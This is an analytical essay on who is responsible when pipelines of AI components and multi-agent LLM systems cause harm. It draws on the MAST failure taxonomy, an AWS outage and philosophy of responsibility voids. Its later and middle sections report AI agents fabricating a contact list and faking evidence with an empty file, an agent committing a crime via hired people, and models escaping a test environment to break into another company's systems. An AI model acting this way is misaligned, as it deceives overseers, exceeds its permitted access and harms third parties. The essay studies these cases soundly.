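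Computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan specifying which machines should receive traffic. Another program, the Enactor, applied these plans. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor so that the system would keep working if one failed.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but met unusually long delays.
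2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The faster Enactor then started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that check was now out of date.
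5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was by then the one in use. DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.

The deletion also left the system in a state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2.40 the next morning, but other services had problems until the afternoon. The software that manages AWS's physical servers needed DynamoDB to renew its hold on each server, and many of these holds expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many holds to renew that renewals timed out before they finished, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this situation.

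Later that morning, AWS had a conflict like the imaginary insurer's. The system that checks the health of network equipment started using new servers before they had received their network settings. Healthy equipment therefore failed its checks, and the automation removed it from service, then restored it when the next check succeeded.

Checking that a plan is new, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are all reasonable rules. AWS called their interaction a latent defect in its automation. AWS designed all of these programs itself, so a race like this can occur without several suppliers. It switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, could remove after failed health checks.

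### What goes wrong among language-model agents

Many current pipelines consist of agents, which are language models run by software that lets them use tools and act in repeated steps. The best-known study of how groups of agents fail, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

Six experts read about 150 traces, which are records of everything the agents wrote and did during a task, and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. In the final rounds of testing the list, three annotators labelled traces separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers then checked a language model against the human labels and used it to help extend the dataset to 1,642 traces from seven agent systems working on programming, mathematics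 and general tasks.

| Category | Share of failures | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
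| Task verification | 24% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The category names do not reliably show whether a failure occurs between components or inside one. The largest item under inter-agent misalignment is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which by definition occurs within one agent. Without that item, the category falls from 32 to 19 per cent. A single agent can also drift off a task. The failures that most clearly occur between agents are unasked questions, ignored input, withheld information and restarted conversations, which together make up about 12 per cent. In one example, an agent that managed a phone service did not pass on the required username format, the supervising agent did not ask for it, and the system kept failing to log in.

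Some failures in the other categories also concern the whole system. A missing check is not a fault in any single agent if no agent was assigned to do it, whereas a checker that does its job badly is a faulty component. MAST therefore shows that failures between agents are common, but it cannot give their exact share. The figures also changed as the dataset grew. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a version of MAST based on just over 200 traces, in which inter-agent misalignment made up 37 per cent of failures.

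Cemri and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by reorganising a system called ChatDev while keeping the same model. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. Clarifying the roles so that the chief executive agent had the final say raised task success by 9.4 per cent. ChatDev had also approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check of the finished program against the purpose of the task raised success by 15.6 per cent. Many tasks still failed after these changes.

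Most of the traces came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models companies use in late 2026. The systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks, but these rates are weak evidence of how often current systems fail. The tasks were also mostly benchmarks run by researchers, without the contracts and trade secrets that separate real suppliers.

Later work divides failures more explicitly by where they arise. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes AgentFail, a taxonomy that sorts causes by whether they lie in an agent, the workflow that connects agents, or the platform that runs them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a failure more than one label where necessary, because causes can interact. These interactions also complicate automated fault-finding,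 which often looks for one responsible component.

Reid and colleagues describe an incident in which causes inside and between agents combined. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies work together, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared folder. The other agents treated the file as evidence that the list was real, and the group spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One agent invented the list, but the error lasted because the shared folder did not record where a file came from or what evidence supported it.

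MAST deals mainly with tasks that visibly fail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collected incidents from a working agent system. In these incidents, no task visibly failed, every detector reported normal operation, and people discovered the problems hours or even months later. They are closer to the harms in the earlier examples, where each component passes its own test, and a study that starts from failed tasks will tend to miss them.

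### Is a poor specification to blame?

In several of these cases, components that worked as specified still did harm because their specifications were poor. AWS could have required an Enactor to recheck a plan's age before each change. The insurer could have given both services the same definition of an active customer.

The reply is less convincing about the employer's two tests. Each would be fair alongside some other test, so neither has a bad specification. The pair needs a requirement of its own, and a company that sells one test cannot write that requirement without knowing about the other. With compounding errors, a better specification may not be possible. If no one can do better than 98 per cent at each stage, the hospital has to decide whether 88.6 per cent is good enough for its letters or whether to pay people to check them.

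Machine learning adds a difficulty because engineers rarely have a complete specification of what a trained model should do. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason why such models do not behave like ordinary software modules, which engineers can improve separately. Engineers often use a test score in place of the specification, but the distance model's score improved even though the model became less accurate far from the car.

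Clearer instructions do not always help either. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a word game that picks a new word each day and explicitly told it not to use a fixed list, but it used one anyway. ChatDev did not follow the specification it was given, and a more detailed one might have failed in the same way. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checks on components cannot replace checks on the whole system, and that the results must reach someone who can act on them.

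The sceptic is still right to look for a human decision behind the harm. By Thompson's criteria, people who connect components for a living have a weak excuse if they did not expect errors to accumulate or definitions to clash, since both are common. In the AWS and Uber cases, a single company was able to write requirements for the whole system. But a hospital that buys transcription, summarising and translation from three companies may have a good specification for each component and still lack one for the letter that reaches the patient.

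## Can an outcome be one for which no individual is responsible?

If a hospital never wrote requirements for the finished letter, someone may still be to blame, such as the manager who should have written them. A responsibility void exists only if everyone who contributed has a good excuse. Philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about whether this can happen when competent people follow sensible rules. They mostly use committees as examples, because voting rules are simple enough to analyse exactly.

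The philosopher Philip Pettit believes that a group can be responsible for a decision even when none of its members is, which he calls the problem of no hands. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, thought this conclusion premature and proposed a test for whether individuals are responsible in any given case.

### The three conditions

According to Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold.

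- Agency: the person can act intentionally, make plans and tell right from wrong. Someone who makes a mess while sleepwalking is not responsible for it.
- Causal contribution: something the person did, or failed to do, was a cause of the outcome.
- A reasonable chance to avoid contributing: a bank teller is not responsible for a robbery if the only way to stop it was to risk death.

For the causal condition, Braham and van Hees use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from legal theory. A simpler test is whether the outcome would have happened without the person, but that goes wrong when more people act than the task needs. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. If any one had stood aside, the other two would still have freed the jogger, so by the simpler test none of the three caused the rescue.

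Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The lifting by two of the walkers, Ann and Ben, was enough to move the trunk, but Ben's lifting alone was not. Ann was therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to Ben and to the third walker, Cal.

The third condition requires that a person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, whether or not they could have prevented it. If two snipers fire at the same moment and each bullet is fatal, neither could have saved the victim by holding fire. But each could have avoided being a cause of the death, so both are responsible. Braham and van Hees express this with probabilities. Let p(s) be the probability, given what a person reasonably believes, that action s will be a cause of the harm. Someone who helped cause the harm by doing s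 is responsible if they had a reasonable alternative t with p(t) < p(s). A driver who hands over a car to an armed thief has no reasonable alternative, so is not responsible for what the thief does with it.

### The discursive dilemma

Pettit's main example is a committee of three workers who must decide whether everyone should give up some pay to buy a safety device. Under the rules, they vote on three questions and buy the device if a majority answers yes to each.

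| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable pay cut? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each worker opposes the purchase, but for a different reason, so every question passes by two votes to one and the pay cut goes ahead. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Pettit imagines the spouses of the poorer workers complaining. Each worker can answer that they were against the pay cut and could not have foreseen what the procedure would do. Pettit concludes that the spouses "can only blame the corporate group as a whole". This conclusion assumes that a group can be an agent in its own right.

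Braham and van Hees reply that each worker did cause the decision. Every question passed by a single vote, so any worker could have stopped the purchase by changing one yes to no. Each could also have made sure not to contribute by voting no on everything. All three are therefore responsible, provided it was reasonable for them to vote against their honest opinions.

The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Braham and van Hees concede that Pettit is right if voting untruthfully was not a reasonable option. They think untruthful voting is often reasonable when a committee disagrees about interests or values, but less so when its members are experts whose job is to report what they believe.

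Sincere voters may still lack a good excuse. Braham and van Hees mention an argument by Hindriks that it is always reasonable to give the true answer, so people can be responsible for their mistaken beliefs. If the three questions were the right ones and the purchase was a mistake, the true answer to at least one question was no. A majority answered yes to it, so at least two workers were wrong. They have a good excuse only if they took reasonable care in forming their opinions. If the true answers were all yes, the purchase was justified and the workers were wrong to oppose it.

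The result also depends on where the analysis begins. If the workers had voted directly on whether to buy the device, they would have rejected it by three votes to none, but someone chose to have them vote question by question. Braham and van Hees note that a committee member who looks innocent at the moment of voting may be responsible for an earlier decision, such as agreeing to join the committee.

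### Procedures with and without voids

In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) asked whether responsibility voids can occur even if members may vote however they like. They studied groups of three or more people who vote on yes-or-no criteria, with a fixed rule that turns the group's answers into a decision. Members know the rule but have no idea how the others will vote.

In their account, one vote is better than another for avoiding a decision if it avoids that decision whenever the other vote would, and in at least one further case. A member has an excuse if no other vote was better in this sense than the one they cast. A void occurs when the group makes a decision for which every member has this excuse.

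Duijf and Van De Putte proved that voids cannot occur under a monotonic rule. A rule is monotonic if a yes on a given criterion always pushes the decision in the same direction, if it has any effect. The workers' rule is monotonic because a yes can only help the purchase. A worker's best way to prevent the purchase is to vote no on all three criteria, and if everyone did that, the purchase would fail. So whenever it succeeds, somebody voted otherwise and is responsible. When a procedure decides each criterion by simple majority and has no voids, a majority of the members is always responsible.

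Some other rules are also free of voids, but not all are. In one of Duijf and Van De Putte's examples, three experts advise a government on a farming policy. They vote on whether it would create serious inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs one. The government adopts the policy if there would be no serious inequality and the other two answers match. A yes vote on whether the policy would produce a surplus therefore favors adopting it if the country needs a surplus and counts against it if not.

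All three experts answer that there would be no inequality, that there would be a surplus, and that the country does not need a surplus. The government rejects the policy, which turns out to be a mistake. The table shows what would have happened if one expert had answered differently, for three combinations of answers from the other two. Every expert in the table answers "no inequality", since answering otherwise could only have counted against the policy.

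| Other two experts | "Surplus, no need" (actual vote) | "No surplus, no need" | "Surplus, need" | "No surplus, need" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "surplus, no need" | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| "Surplus, need" and "no surplus, need" | Adopted | Rejected | Adopted | Rejected |
| "No surplus, no need" and "no surplus, need" | Adopted | Adopted | Rejected | Rejected |

The top row shows what happened. Every alternative vote does worse than the actual one in at least one of the other rows, so none is a better way to avoid rejection. All three experts therefore have an excuse, and nobody is responsible for rejecting the policy. Under the same rule, however, someone is always responsible when the government adopts a policy.

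This example proves that voids are logically possible, but it is a strange model of blame. The experts agreed, and their answers implied that the government should reject the policy. Most people would say that they were responsible for the rejection. Duijf and Van De Putte's definition does not hold them responsible because it ignores what members believe and assumes that they cannot guess one another's votes. An expert who expected most colleagues to answer "surplus, no need" would have known that answering "no surplus" gave the policy a better chance.

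The same problem arises in a more familiar procedure, which some committees use: they accept candidates who meet every criterion, reject those who meet none, and discuss the rest. A yes vote can move a candidate into or out of the middle group, depending on the other votes, so neither a yes nor a no is always the better way to keep a candidate out of it. Companies that sort cases into "approve", "decline" and "refer" use the same kind of rule, and an applicant could wait in the referral queue for months without any of the voters being responsible for putting them there.

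### Two friends who fail to meet

Responsibility voids can also arise without a vote. In Braham and van Hees's example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each is equally likely to go to Grand Central Station or Café Central. One goes to the station, the other to the café, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because the other place offered no better chance of success.

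Failing to meet a friend is a minor harm, but Braham and van Hees argue that some coordination failures are serious. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who described one such failure among Indian sharecroppers as a source of poverty.

The friends' excuse covers only their choice of place. They also forgot to agree on one, and a phone call beforehand would have prevented the problem. As with the workers, the responsibility void may disappear once we consider earlier mistakes. It remains only if the friends also had a good excuse for forgetting.

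### A stricter test

Responsibility voids become far more common if responsibility requires the power to prevent an outcome whatever other people do. Naumov and Tao (2025) use this test in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. In a committee of three that decides by majority in a secret ballot, no member has that power, so no member is responsible for anything the committee decides, even unanimously. If everyone can see all earlier choices, Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure is free of voids only if, however events unfold, there is a point at which one person could have forced either result. When people have less information, a person is responsible only if they also knew which action would prevent the outcome. Someone who draws the shorter of two straws could have avoided it by picking the other, but had no way of knowing which to pick.

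In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) show how the order of decisions matters under this test. Three factories stand around three lakes, and each must dump waste into one of the two lakes beside it. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. When the factories choose at the same time, none can guarantee that all the fish survive, so none is responsible if any die.

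If the factories choose in turn, and each sees the earlier choices, fish die in six of the eight possible sequences. In two of the six, the last factory is responsible because it could have used a lake that neither of the others had used. In the other four, no factory is responsible, although the second factory's choice made the deaths certain. The second factory is not responsible because it could not have guaranteed that the fish would survive, since the last factory might have chosen badly. If one company controls the last two factories, someone is always responsible when fish die, because that company can always arrange for all the fish to survive.

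Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that one could blame the second factory under a different sense of responsibility. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls the strict definition inadequate for group decisions because it so often leaves nobody responsible. Braham and van Hees's test is better for judging blame. Under the strict test, neither sniper would be responsible for the victim's death, since neither could have prevented it. The strict test is more useful to someone designing a system, who needs to know whether anybody will be able to stop a harm.

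### Three models, three criteria

Pettit, Braham and van Hees, and Duijf and Van De Putte wrote about people, so applying their arguments to AI components is an inference. Some parts of those arguments apply better than others.

Suppose a hospital uses three models from different suppliers to help decide which patients can go home. Each model reads a patient's notes and scores the patient on three criteria. An orchestrator takes the majority score for each criterion and recommends discharge if the patient passes all three.

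| | Condition stable? | Can manage medicines? | Help at home? | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each model's scores, taken alone, would have kept this patient in hospital, but the orchestrator recommends discharge and a doctor accepts the recommendation. The patient has help at home and can manage the medicines, but is not stable and collapses the next day.

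Braham and van Hees reply to Pettit that a worker could block the pay cut by voting no on everything. This reply does not work for the models, because a bounded service cannot vote strategically. It receives the notes and returns three scores, without access to the other models' scores or the rule that combines them, and it has no stake in the final decision. A general-purpose model given the rule might be able to adjust its scores to get a particular result. The hospital would have good reason to prevent this, because the scores would no longer measure the patient's condition.

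The services fail the agency condition because they do not form intentions about the patient or tell right from wrong. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets a lower bar for current AI systems by counting any action that results from a program's correct operation as under the system's control. He also treats responsibility as weaker than blame, so a system could be responsible in his sense without deserving blame. Mohsen and Naumov likewise call an AI agent responsible when it could have prevented a harm. Neither use of "responsible" makes a scoring model a proper target of blame. Some philosophers think learning machines create a separate responsibility gap because nobody can predict or control them.

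### The people behind the models

The test therefore has to cover the people who supplied the models, wrote the combining rule, bought the system and accepted its advice. Nearly all of them meet the causal condition. The discharge depended on six yes scores, two for each criterion, and each supplier's model produced two of the six. Even supplier A contributed, although its model was right about all three criteria.

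Most of the causation in a pipeline is indirect, so tracing it takes some care. Beckers points out that in Braham and van Hees's mathematical model, outcomes follow directly from people's choices, so the model cannot represent an action that has its effect through another action. He proposes causal models instead, which give each intermediate step its own equation.

Braham and van Hees recognise a related problem with conditional plans. One assassin poisons a victim, and another plans to shoot only if there has been no poisoning. The NESS test, if applied to their plans, counts the second assassin as a cause of the death, although that assassin did nothing. A backup service that runs only when the main service fails raises a similar problem. The remedy is to apply the test to what each person or component actually did, in the order it happened.

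Since so many people contributed, the outcome depends mainly on who had a reasonable chance to avoid contributing.

Supplier A has a good excuse, unless it knew how the hospital would combine the scores and could have warned of the danger. Suppliers B and C sold models that wrongly scored the patient as stable. If they tested the models on similar patients and disclosed the error rates accurately, a single error within those rates is weak evidence of fault. If one of them knew that its model did badly with, say, kidney patients and did not disclose this, it has no such excuse.

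The engineer who wrote the combining rule had better options. The software could have compared the models' overall verdicts, which were three to none against discharge, or sent such cases to a doctor with a warning. Ordinary testing should reveal the discursive dilemma even to an engineer who has never heard of it. The pattern occurs when each model answers no to exactly one criterion, and each to a different one, which can happen in six ways. If each model independently answers yes to each criterion 90 per cent of the time, the probability of this pattern is 6 × (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9)³, or about 0.3 per cent. A trial on 10,000 old records would produce about 32 cases. Real models' answers are not independent, so the true number would differ, but a competent engineer would look for such cases before patients depended on the system.

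The manager who bought the system could have insisted on that trial. The doctor's excuse depends on what the screen showed and how much time the doctor had to read the notes. A doctor who had two minutes for each patient and saw only "discharge recommended" has a better excuse than one who saw the three sets of scores and ignored them.

### When a void survives

A responsibility void would remain if all these people had done their jobs well. Suppose the suppliers disclosed their error rates, the engineer tested the rule and sent disagreements to a doctor, and the doctor read the notes carefully. If nothing in the notes showed that the patient was unstable, nobody had a reasonable way to lower the risk. People ordinarily call this bad luck, and it could have happened without any AI.

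Pipelines create a more distinctive problem when suppliers do not know about one another. Suppose one company's service writes dates with the day first, and another's reads them with the month first, so a prescription that should end on 3 April ends on 4 March. Both conventions are common, so the suppliers resemble the two friends. But each supplier could have written the month as a word, and whoever connected the services could have checked the format. Because these precautions are easy, people usually can't be excused for failing to take them.

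The excuse is stronger if no person chose the combination. An orchestrator might pick services from a large market while it runs and assemble a pipeline that nobody has seen before. Neither the suppliers nor the company running the orchestrator could have tested that pipeline. But the company chose to allow untested combinations. It could have restricted the orchestrator to approved ones, limited what new combinations could do, or checked their results before anyone acted on them. Someone is responsible for a resulting harm unless the company took the precautions that the stakes justified.

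Mohsen and Naumov propose a precaution of this kind. In a larger version of their example, six factories dump waste in turn, and a lake's fish die only if all four factories beside it use that lake. Three AI agents each control two factories. Whenever fish die, at least two agents had a chance to prevent it. The people running the agents would have two opportunities to catch an error by any one of them, whether or not the agents can deserve blame.

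### Rare or common?

In 2011 Braham and van Hees wrote that the conditions for responsibility voids were "so restrictive as to reduce the philosophical or institutional significance" of the problem, as Duijf and Van De Putte quote them. They were considering committees, and have since said that the argument is unconvincing elsewhere. A pipeline is unlike a committee because its suppliers may never communicate, may not know what decision their outputs affect, and cannot reasonably falsify those outputs to change that decision. Each of these facts supports an excuse that a committee member would lack.

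But most of these excuses apply to the suppliers, and a pipeline also has people who connect the components and decide to use it. They can usually test the whole pipeline, restrict it or keep it away from decisions where mistakes would be serious. The Tempe crash might have looked like a void to someone who examined only the software components, until investigators found that managers knew operators were using phones. Far fewer people investigate a wrong letter or a mistaken discharge, so victims may often fail to find the person responsible even when there is one.

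Duijf and Van De Putte leave the likelihood of voids to future research, and their theorems cannot show how often real pipelines produce them. On the arguments so far, voids are probably more common in pipelines than in committees, but much less common than suppliers' excuses suggest. The same void is also hard to repeat. The first patient harmed by an unforeseeable interaction may have nobody to blame, but once the hospital knows about the interaction, its managers cannot plead ignorance if it harms another patient.

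Pettit worried that members of a group could organise their affairs so that none of them was ever responsible. A company could try this with a pipeline by dividing the work among suppliers and never testing the result. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions this would fail, because choosing not to test is itself an avoidable contribution to the harm. But they also proved that a procedure with no responsibility voids must either leave people responsible for different features of the same outcome or let one person dictate the result.

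## What changes when AI components do work that officials or employees did?

Pipelines often take over work from people who, like committee members, understand what they are deciding and can speak up about it. In a housing benefit office, one clerk might copy details from the form, another check the applicant's income, a third decide the claim and a fourth write the letter. If a form gives a weekly income of £31,000, the first clerk has no duty to check it, but will probably guess that the applicant meant £310.00 and tell the colleague who checks incomes. A service that only extracts numbers will pass on £31,000, and the next service will reject the claim because the income is too high.

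| | An official | A component limited to its task | What designers could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a case looks wrong | Can draw on anything they know | Detects only what its task covers | Plausibility checks, confidence scores, broader instructions |
| Refuse | Can decline and give reasons | Returns an answer whenever the input has the right format | A "cannot decide" output, and a person to receive the case |
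| Warn a colleague | Can phone, write or go to a superior | Sends only the outputs its interface allows | A field for warnings that later stages must read |
| Be punished | Can lose pay, a job or a reputation | Cannot suffer a penalty | Nothing |

General-purpose models make it easier to build components that notice problems, refuse to proceed and give warnings, because the models have already learned what ordinary incomes look like and can follow an instruction to report anything odd. But a component's maker cannot alone make its warnings useful. Whoever connects the services has to make the next stage take each warning as input or send the case to a person. Too many warnings also do harm because people get used to them, as the Therac-25 operator did with error messages that rarely mattered.

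Designers cannot give an AI component the ability to be punished. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that it makes sense to hold someone responsible only if praise or punishment can affect them, and that neither affects today's machines. *Find the Gap* adds that the people behind a system are often hard to hold responsible too, because few of them have roles that require them to answer to those it harms. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty component, which may prevent a repeat without punishing anybody, but an official's fear of blame can prevent the first mistake. When a component replaces an official who was careful for fear of blame, that care has to come from the people who build, connect and buy the component.

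A company could use a second model to review the first one's decisions, but the public might not accept this as a substitute for human scrutiny. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with hypothetical cases in which citizens considered people more legitimate than AI systems for holding others to account.

### Two problems that look alike

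People have abilities that AI components lack, but they do not always use them. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were closed, and the designers had not fitted a light to alert the captain. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to illustrate the problem of many hands. Several people were at fault, and no machine did anything unpredictable. The difficulty is working out how much blame each person deserves.

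Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described a different problem, which can arise with only one manufacturer and one machine. He imagined a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

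Matthias starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. This is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, and so has control over the machine. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning in use. The manufacturer of a lift that learns, for example, doesn't know what it will do after a year in a particular building. The operator can't find out by looking inside, because a neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers with no readable meaning. Some errors are also unavoidable, because a lift that learns by trial and error must sometimes try the wrong thing. Matthias concludes that blaming either the manufacturer or the operator would be unjust, and that society will not give up such machines.

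A pipeline can have both problems. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* describes a doctor who follows a language model's recommendation and harms a patient. The developer never saw the patient, the doctor may not understand how the model produced its answer, and the hospital may lack the expertise to evaluate what it bought.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime by hiring people online for small jobs. Neither the user nor the developer predicted the crime, and the people hired may not know they are taking part in it. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise small jobs, although some users call it a scam. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a club in Barcelona.

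The two problems need different remedies. Making the components perfectly predictable would close Matthias's gap, but it would not have helped the patient whose prescription ended a month early because two services wrote dates differently, since both services were already entirely predictable.

### Is there really a gap?

Matthias's critics often object that he requires too much control for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of a learning machine to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car during the seizure, but knew about the risk and chose to drive. People who deploy a learning machine likewise know what kinds of accident to expect, even if they cannot predict when one will happen. On this view, a responsibility gap remains only where the person could not have foreseen the harm,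 did not cause it, or could not decide freely.

A recent incident supports this reply. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects news reports from July 2026 about OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's system had done this "on its own". But a company that seals off a test has foreseen that a model might get out, even if no one predicted the target or the method.

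Matthias partly anticipates the objection. He argues that knowing that, for example, 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly is no use, because it does not guarantee that a particular lift will. But in a footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. This concedes much of the objection, because a hospital's managers need error rates to decide whether to use a system, even though they cannot use those rates to predict which letter will be wrong.

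The epilepsy comparison is less convincing about who should be held responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* regards the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious person to hold responsible for a crash. But drivers with epilepsy know their own condition, whereas an occupant cannot test the car and knows far less about its risks than the manufacturer does. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act generally does not hold the occupant responsible for how the car drives itself.

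*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* reports that Daniel Tigard denies there is a responsibility gap. In his view, either we can trace responsibility to a person, who is then responsible, or nobody is a suitable target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. Matthias would accept part of this. In his example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. But Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases much more common, and Tigard's argument does not reduce their number.

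Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like organisations, which many philosophers and most legal systems already hold responsible. But unlike a company, a service that extracts numbers from forms cannot pay a fine from its own money or reform its own procedures, so List's proposal could suit only systems with much wider powers than a bounded component has.

Another reply is that a gap might not matter much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that engineers can repair the machine to prevent repeats, and that society can honour a victim in other ways, such as a funeral. In a pipeline, though, the repair may be nobody's job. Victims may also want an explanation more than a punishment. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates gaps in culpability, where nobody deserves blame, from gaps in accountability, where nobody can explain what happened.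 The benefits office can owe an applicant an explanation even if everyone who worked on the system was careful.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation, not to complexity. This seems largely right for pipelines. Drexler's bounded services should make Matthias's gap smaller, because the worst a translation service can do is mistranslate. But they also increase the number of people who each control a small part of the process. A company that replaces one unpredictable system with ten predictable ones may therefore end up with a problem of many hands instead of a responsibility gap.

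### Two excuses for component makers

When a component contributes to a harm, its maker may say they did not know how it would be used. Thompson rejects ignorance as an excuse if it is deliberate or negligent, and thinks the standard of negligence should depend partly on how much is at stake for society.

A company might sell face recognition for sorting holiday photographs, and a reseller might build it into police software that identifies the wrong man as a suspect. The company has a good excuse if it had no reason to expect this use and described its product's limits honestly. The excuse fails if the company's sales staff visit police forces, if it heard about the police software and kept supplying the reseller, or if it chose not to ask customers how they used the product so that it would not know.

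*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact. A supplier cannot use confidentiality as an excuse, because it knew about the risk. A supplier that did not know is excused only if reasonable testing would have missed the problem. Suppliers have the best excuse when the harm comes from the interaction of their technologies.

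The other common excuse is "If we hadn't supplied it, someone else would have." Thompson answers that if this excused one supplier, it would excuse every supplier that might have taken its place, and nobody would be responsible for something that somebody plainly did. He therefore counts an action as a cause if, with no substitute available, the outcome would not have happened without it.

A maker deciding whether to refuse an order may still reasonably consider what refusing would achieve. If a rival would supply the same component the next day, lobbying for a rule that binds both companies might protect more people. The rival's willingness to supply the component is relevant to that decision, but it does not excuse a maker that supplied it.

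Some makers also say that they had no choice. Thompson takes them to mean, in most cases, that they did not choose which options they had. A small software company that has to accept a cloud provider's standard contract can truthfully say this about the contract, but it still decided what to build on the provider's service and whom to sell it to.

### What practitioners say

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers should consider how their systems might do harm. Those interviewed often felt that such questions were outside their agency, capability or responsibility, because they worked on modules that many other people would handle after them.

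Lack of power and lack of knowledge can both be excuses under Thompson's criteria. An engineer's belief that a question is someone else's job is an excuse only if it is someone else's job, or if the engineer has good reason to think so. Widder (2023), summarising the study, wrote that supply chains lead people to disavow accountability for anything that requires scrutiny of earlier components or later uses. Problems between components are likely to show up in those earlier components and later uses.

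For *Many hands make many fingers to point*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people in AI research, law and policy. Participants said that accountability was difficult because so many parties share the work of designing, developing, deploying and regulating AI. The researchers were particularly concerned about users who do not understand a system well enough to challenge it. They concluded that people should be able to question and adjust an accountable system while using it. The benefits applicant, for example, would need a way to say that the income was £310.

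We can't tell from either study how common these attitudes are, or whether modular work causes them. Engineers who build whole systems might make the same excuses. Cisco, a networking equipment maker, paid for the study by Slota and colleagues, and the acknowledgements name 18 of the 26 participants, who may have spoken more cautiously as a result. Both sets of interviews took place before companies used AI agents on today's scale.

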